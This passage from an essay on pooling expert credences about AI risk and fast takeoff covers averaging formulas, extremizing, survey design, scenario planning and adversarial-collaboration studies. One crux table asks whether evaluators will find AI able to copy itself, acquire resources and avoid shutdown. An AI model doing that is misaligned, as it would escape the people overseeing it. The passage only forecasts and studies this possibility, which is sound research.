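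The cutoff may also do more harm than good. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts answering 20 test questions. Performance weights without the optimized cutoff reduced the forecasting penalty on new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimized cutoff, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and the gain nearly disappeared.

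These results may not carry over to fast takeoff. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) points out that these results all concern quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples, and that testing experts on the probabilities of events takes many more questions. Even for quantities, critics cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) think that ten questions are too few to measure calibration and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

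The committee's test questions would have to be about things like benchmark scores. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions barely correlated with views about long-term risk. Unless the committee has a better test, it should probably start by giving its two experts equal weight.

### Two ways to average

Equal weights don't settle the answer, because there is more than one way to average probabilities. The simplest is the arithmetic mean:

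*p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n*

For 0.1% and 20%, this gives 10.05%. The main alternative is to convert each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

*o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)*

The odds are 0.001 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second. Their product is 0.00025, and its square root is about 0.016. Converting back gives a probability of 1.6%, less than a sixth of the other answer.

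The arithmetic mean suits a committee that thinks one of the two experts has the right model but can't tell which. The 20% estimate then has a 50% chance of being right, so it alone contributes ten percentage points to the average. The geometric mean is appropriate if both experts are estimating the same thing with some error, and each is as likely to give odds ten times too high as ten times too low.

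The formulas also differ in how much influence they give to a very low credence. If the doubter says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 10%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.6% to 0.05%. If the doubter says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever anyone else thinks. A committee that uses the geometric mean therefore relies heavily on the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, which people have great trouble judging. The arithmetic mean gives a very low credence too little influence, since it can't go below 10% while the other expert stays at 20%, no matter how good the doubter's reasons are.

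Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. With the geometric mean, the committee gets 14% whether it pools the credences before or after the experts update. With the arithmetic mean, it gets 53% if it pools first and 36% if the experts update first. The two arithmetic results differ because the second expert thought the evidence more likely and should now get more weight. If the committee adjusts the weights to reflect this, it gets 53% either way.

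When a forecast has parts, the arithmetic mean has an advantage over the geometric mean of odds, because the averaged parts still add up to the averaged total. Suppose two experts both give a 20% chance to a takeoff in 2027 or 2028. One splits it into 1% and 19%, the other into 10% and 10%. The arithmetic means for the two years add up to 20%. The geometric means of the odds, converted back to probabilities, add up to only 17%, even though both experts said 20%.

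Track records don't help much in choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds. According to Hanea and colleagues, averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, has outperformed simpler methods in earlier research. In their own comparison of many methods, most performed about equally well. But much of this evidence comes from questions like whether Turkey would release a particular prisoner by a given date. If two experts give credences of 30% and 60%, averaging the probabilities gives 45% and averaging the log odds gives 44.5%, so thousands of questions like this would provide little evidence about which method to trust when the credences are 0.1% and 20%.

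The arithmetic mean seems the safer default when the event is unprecedented and the experts have incompatible models. The committee doesn't know which expert is right, and 1.6% would mostly reflect how small a number the doubter chose.

### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

Averages tend to be too close to 50% when experts have different evidence. The two flatmates who wanted to know if a shop was open had credences of 80% and 40%, and the right answer was 73%. The geometric mean of their odds gives only 62%. Squaring that mean gives the right answer because the flatmates' evidence was independent and both had started from 50%. Statisticians call this "extremizing", since it usually moves the result away from 50%.

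Extremizing doesn't help if the experts have the same evidence. If two people both say 10% after reading the same METR report, the committee has only one reason to believe 10%, and their agreement doesn't justify going lower.

Squaring the pooled odds can also push the result in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts start at 1%, each finds independent evidence for the hypothesis, and each moves to 10%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, so someone who knew both should be at 55%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 1.2%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. The committee should push the result away from the experts' shared starting point rather than away from 50%. Hanea and colleagues mention a method like this but note that the base rate is usually unknown in practice.

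They also show how much the result depends on the amount of extremizing. For a dataset of 25 claims from psychology and related fields, they chose the adjustment that worked best once the outcomes were known. That adjustment turns a pooled 60% into about 77%. It would turn the committee's 10% into about 0.01%, a tenth of even the doubter's number.

### What a single number leaves out

If both experts had said 10%, the arithmetic mean would also have been 10%, but there might have been nothing to investigate. When one says 0.1% and the other 20%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and finding out why could change the committee's decision.

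Averaging ranges can hide a disagreement even more thoroughly. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the end points gives an equally narrow range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible. IDEA's recommended method averages end points this way, though Jiang and colleagues note that the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

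The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pairs its likelihood terms, such as "unlikely", with a separate scale for confidence. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The panel normally gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has high confidence.

Separate scales for likelihood and confidence distinguish how probable an outcome is from how firm that estimate is. A fair ten-sided die has a 10% chance of landing on 7, and one more roll shouldn't change that estimate. A committee could also give fast takeoff a 10% chance, but with low confidence, because a year of new evidence might move the estimate to 1% or 50%. Under the panel's usual practice, fast takeoff would get no likelihood because confidence is low. That is honest, but it gives little help to someone who has to set a budget.

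Reporting a range is another option, as long as readers know what it represents. "0.1% to 20%" could mean that the experts are spread evenly between those numbers, that they cluster at the two ends, or that one expert can't be more precise. Publishing the individual credences, without names if necessary, is usually better.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one within about a year. Reporting only the average forecast would have concealed how much the experts disagreed about what AI would soon be able to do.

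### Should surveys ask for probabilities at all?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. Their main target is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that the resulting numbers hide how uncertain researchers are and leave them no room to describe the risks in another way.

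O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about which one thing worried them most about AI. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses from almost 100,000 invitations. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

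The criticism of probability surveys is partly right. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

But answers to the open question can't replace probability estimates. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, while another who gives extinction a 0.1% chance might worry about it most because it would be so bad. We therefore can't infer anyone's credence from the answers, and they are weak evidence that researchers don't expect superintelligence. The share who named existential risk also depends on how the answers were coded, since another 4% named alignment and control, which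 are closely related. Finally, the responses predate most of the progress that has since changed forecasters' minds.

A better survey would ask for a probability and the reasons for it, vary the wording at random, and publish the whole spread of answers. It would also let people say they have no useful estimate.

### Scenarios and a map of the dispute

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, relies more on scenarios. It treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: AI progress could slow down, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically, for example if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This lets experts who disagree about the probabilities sign the same document. But "plausible" can mean 1% or 50%, so readers can't tell how seriously to take the third path.

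Reports like this also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report. The second edition came out in February 2026, nine months before METR's findings at Anthropic gave the third path much more support.

The review by Sarma and colleagues, from April 2026, tries to explain *why* experts disagree about AGI. It identifies three cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. The first is whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough for AGI. The second is how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and the third is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. The review then describes four typical positions:

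| Position | When AGI arrives | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s | AI speeds up AI research, and society changes rapidly |
| Current methods need some new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s | AI improves gradually |
| Current methods will hit fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Too early to ask |
| The economy will be slow to change | Views vary | AI may improve quickly in the laboratory, but transforms the economy in the 2040s or later |

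The map helps show which disagreements are real. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The map also identifies the evidence that should matter to each side. For the third crux, the best evidence would be how much AI research is done by AI, although the review warns that more automation may only keep progress at its old pace. The review also criticized the lack of public access to the most informative data. METR has since seen some of these data, but readers mostly can't.

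The text of the review discusses an important position that none of the table's four rows describes. People who hold it think AI could automate AI research soon, but that bottlenecks would then delay superintelligence by a decade or more. A doubter who relies on the shortage of computing power for experiments belongs in this group, so a committee that planned only for the positions in the table would overlook one of the better arguments against a fast takeoff.

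The review isn't systematic. According to its disclosure, language models wrote most of the text, and people directed the work and checked the claims and citations. The review is more useful as a guide to the dispute than as evidence about who is right.

### Choosing a policy without agreeing on a number

The committee may not need a single credence if it can find a policy that works tolerably well on every expert's view. Suppose a fast takeoff would cost the country $100 billion with no preparation. A modest plan would cost $2 billion if there is no takeoff and a total of $40 billion if there is one. A crash programme would cost $20 billion without a takeoff and a total of $30 billion with one. The table shows each policy's expected cost, in billions of dollars, at four credences in a fast takeoff.

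| Policy | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.6 | 10 | 20 |
| Modest plan | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 20.2 | 21 | 22 |

The choice of pooling formula determines which policy is cheapest. Doing nothing is cheapest if the experts' probabilities are combined by the geometric mean, which gives 1.6%, and the modest plan is cheapest if they are combined by the arithmetic mean, which gives 10%. The committee can also compare how much worse each policy could be than the best one available. The modest plan is at most about $2 billion worse, if the doubter is right. Doing nothing could be more than $10 billion worse, if the other expert is right, and the crash programme could be almost $20 billion worse. Both experts might accept the modest plan as a reasonable compromise, even though the doubter would rather do nothing.

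Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend preparing for AGI without first agreeing on its probability, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. They want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and to prefer policies they can change as events unfold.

This approach reduces the need for precise credences but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. If the committee dropped the expert at 20% as too extreme, doing nothing would look best again. A doubter with a credence of 0.02% could reasonably say that a fast takeoff doesn't belong on the list, and the committee would again have to ask whether such a low number is justified.

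It is easier to agree in advance on what would trigger a change of plan, because people with very different credences can accept the same trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising any plan that assumes slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, a similar but not identical measure, grew so fast in 2026 that a committee meeting once a year could easily miss when AI crosses the 50% threshold.

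## Does structured debate bring opposing credences together?

The committee could also ask its two experts, the one at 0.1% and the one at 20%, to spend a few months working on their disagreement together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed a method called adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each possible result would mean. A neutral arbiter often settles arguments about the design. Kahneman meant this to replace the usual practice of publishing separate papers and then criticizing each other's in comments and replies.

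Adversarial collaboration aims for a fair test rather than a compromise. Each side makes sure the study measures the right thing, and neither can easily dismiss a result from a test it helped to design. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) quote Kahneman's hope that the method would bring science closer to the ideal of "a cumulative social product".

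Finding a test that everyone accepts can be difficult. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. It explains that every theory has to make a prediction about each experiment, so the researchers may end up testing something peripheral to the theories.

### What the adversaries say

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 of these projects, and 29 replied. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. One objected to the question, saying that what scientists believe beforehand is "not relevant for science".

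Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. If these accounts were all accurate, you would expect at least a few people to report having lost. Isch and colleagues suggest that the losers may have been less likely to reply, or that people still favour their own side even under these conditions. There may also have been few clear losers. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, and thought the results hadn't justified doing so because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

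The survey probably makes adversarial collaboration look better than it is. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, and two of the three researchers who ran the survey had promoted the method for years. The survey also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do it again, though nine of those would want the right opponent or question.

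### Eight weeks on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). The 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

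Half of the participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics. They had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament and given good reasons. The other half were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

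The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern about AI, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

| Group | Median hours spent | Median credence before | Median credence after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
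| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the most worried sceptic finished below the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the debate probably caused little of this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their credences, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 just before the study. A sceptic at 0.12% would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

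### Why didn't they agree?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: the groups misunderstood each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other group had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out an important argument made by the concerned group, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A long list of necessary steps counts against whichever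 outcome requires them, so the omitted argument was a direct reply to one of the sceptics' main arguments.

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years. These outcomes included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

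The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The typical sceptic expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant work this century, but to take centuries more to displace them. The institute lists the reasons for this delay as an open question. The strict definition of catastrophe wasn't the main source of disagreement, because the median sceptic still gave a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

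Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader of the summary suggested that this trust may not be a general preference, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory. To find out, the institute would have to study the same people's views on other subjects.

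### What is a crux worth?

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues had to measure how much the answer to a question would change people's minds, which depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would shift their credence.

Suppose a believer gives fast takeoff 50% and a doubter gives it 2%. An AI company is about to reveal whether research teams with far more AI labour, but no extra chips, kept getting faster. The believer thinks there is a 50% chance that they did, and would move to 80% if so and 20% if not. The doubter thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 11% if so and 1% if not. Each person's current credence equals the average of their two possible future credences, weighted by probability. This must hold because anyone who expects their credence to rise on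 average should already have raised it.

The value of a crux to one person is how much they expect the answer to reduce their logarithmic penalty. At 50%, the believer expects a penalty of 1. If the answer would move them to either 80% or 20%, their expected penalty falls to 0.72, so the crux is worth 0.28, or 28% of the value of knowing for certain whether a fast takeoff will happen. The doubter's expected penalty falls from 0.141 to 0.123, so the crux is worth 0.018 to them, or 13% of the value of knowing for certain.

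We can also calculate how much the answer should reduce the disagreement. The believer and doubter are now 48 percentage points apart. They would be 69 points apart if the teams kept getting faster and 19 if they didn't. To average these, Rosenberg and colleagues would combine the two people's probabilities for the crux by the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 25%. The expected gap is then 31.5 points, so this crux would close about a third of the disagreement. (They rank cruxes by a logarithmic version of this measure.)

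The real cruxes were much weaker. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the best 33. Each cell in the table shows the sceptics' median first, then the concerned group's.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.1% / 23% |
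| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 17% |
| Will three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% | 0.1% / 32% |
| Will AI solve novel mathematical problems? | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | 0.1% / 24% |

The question about copying itself and avoiding shutdown was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In a typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe 0.2% and Yael gave it 22.9%. On a positive finding, Yael would go up to 30.5%, and otherwise down to 19.4%, while Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The expected gap falls from 22.7 points to about 21.7, or by roughly 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, but their own inputs produce the slightly higher number.)

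Even that 5% depends on whose forecast of the finding you use. Because Blake hardly moves, the gap is practically the same as Yael's credence, and Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities, but falls to 20.9 under Blake's, because Blake thinks a positive finding is only half as likely as Yael does. The crux is expected to narrow the gap only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's forecast.

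Someone with a very low credence also can't consistently think it likely that evidence will raise it much. At 0.1%, they can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. This limit is a useful check on a low credence. If someone gives fast takeoff 2% but thinks there is a 20% chance that next year's evidence will take them to 20%, that possibility alone requires a credence of at least 4% now, so 2% is too low.

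The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters became more worried, but wouldn't change it if the alignment researchers became less worried. AI has since solved some famous mathematical problems, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. But as the last row shows, neither group expected this to change its view of the risk much.

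### What does it show if nobody moves?

One reader of the institute's summary thought the result was very bad for the concerned group. They wrote that an argument that can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future.

This would be more convincing if the organizers had chosen the sceptics at random. The sceptics had already spent four months on the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. The organizers wouldn't have recruited anyone whom the tournament's discussions had persuaded.

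Suppose a good argument would persuade 40 out of 100 forecasters and a bad one would persuade 10. Suppose also that people who have resisted an argument once usually resist it again. If you then recruit 11 of the unpersuaded, hardly any will change their minds in either case. You would learn much more from the number persuaded the first time. Few superforecasters changed their minds in the tournament, which is better evidence because it didn't recruit them for their views on AI.

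The reader's argument also applies in the other direction, since the superforecasters failed to persuade the concerned group, several of whom had strong forecasting records of their own. But this failure is weak evidence too, because the organizers had picked the group's members for being concerned and able to explain why.

The study shows that people can spend weeks on the other side's arguments, summarize them fairly well, and still disagree by a factor of 200. To find out how often the arguments persuade people, you need an audience that hasn't heard them.

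### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers an event whose audience included some newcomers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

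About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to hold them back. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That increase exaggerates the effect, because people chose from a few wide ranges, and 61% didn't change their answer. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

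| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's answers before the event. This counts against the obvious explanation that newcomers had more to learn because the others had already taken the arguments into account. If that were so, the others should have arrived with higher credences. Perhaps the effect of a good talk wears off, or people who keep reading also find good replies. The result could also be chance, since the newcomers' row has only 15 people.

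The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after an evening with one advocate and a moderator. There was no similar event with an equally good speaker on the other side, so we don't know how far that speaker would have moved them. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they were less impressed, the true effect was smaller. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so some people may have felt pressure to agree, though the survey was anonymous.

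### Causes or values?

If people disagreed about AI risk because they had different values, more evidence wouldn't bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and critics have appeared. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then found the premises on which optimists and pessimists conflicted. They counted a conflict as a root of the disagreement if it didn't depend on another conflict.

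On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about values. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements follow from that one.

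Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, where differences in values accounted for a third of the conflicts. One guest pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. Another didn't dispute these but thought real human contact was preferable. The sample for this topic was small, so the difference may be due to chance.

People often leave their values unstated, so this method could miss some of them. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, but the results still describe the reasons people give on a podcast, which may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's study also found little sign of a moral conflict.

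Research may eventually narrow disagreements about causes, as they suggest, but a factual question can take decades to answer. The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found for 2030 would close about 5% of a typical gap, because most of the evidence about 2100 won't exist by then. Disagreements about fast takeoff should be easier to resolve, since believers expect it within a few years.

### What this means for the engagement norm

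The sceptics did roughly what the engagement norm requires and ended up at 0.12%, so a low credence doesn't show that someone hasn't engaged with the arguments. Engagement doesn't show that a credence is reasonable either. The concerned group also engaged and ended up at 20%, so at least one of the groups must be badly wrong.

As a rule about how much to inquire, the norm makes most sense for people who are new to a subject. The newcomers at Harvard moved by 12 points on average after about an hour, while the median sceptic moved by 0.02 points after a median of 80 hours. But newcomers are also the easiest for an advocate to mislead, so they should hear the best case from each side before they settle on a credence.

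Engagement can also show that a disagreement matters less than it seemed. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high". People who agree on that can work together on policy without settling which number is right.

In public debate, asking doubters what would change their minds, and by how much, may be more useful than asking them to rebut every argument. The participants in the 2023 study have already said how much the answers to 33 questions would change their minds. Most of those answers will be known by 2030, and we can then check whether the participants change their minds as much as they said they would.
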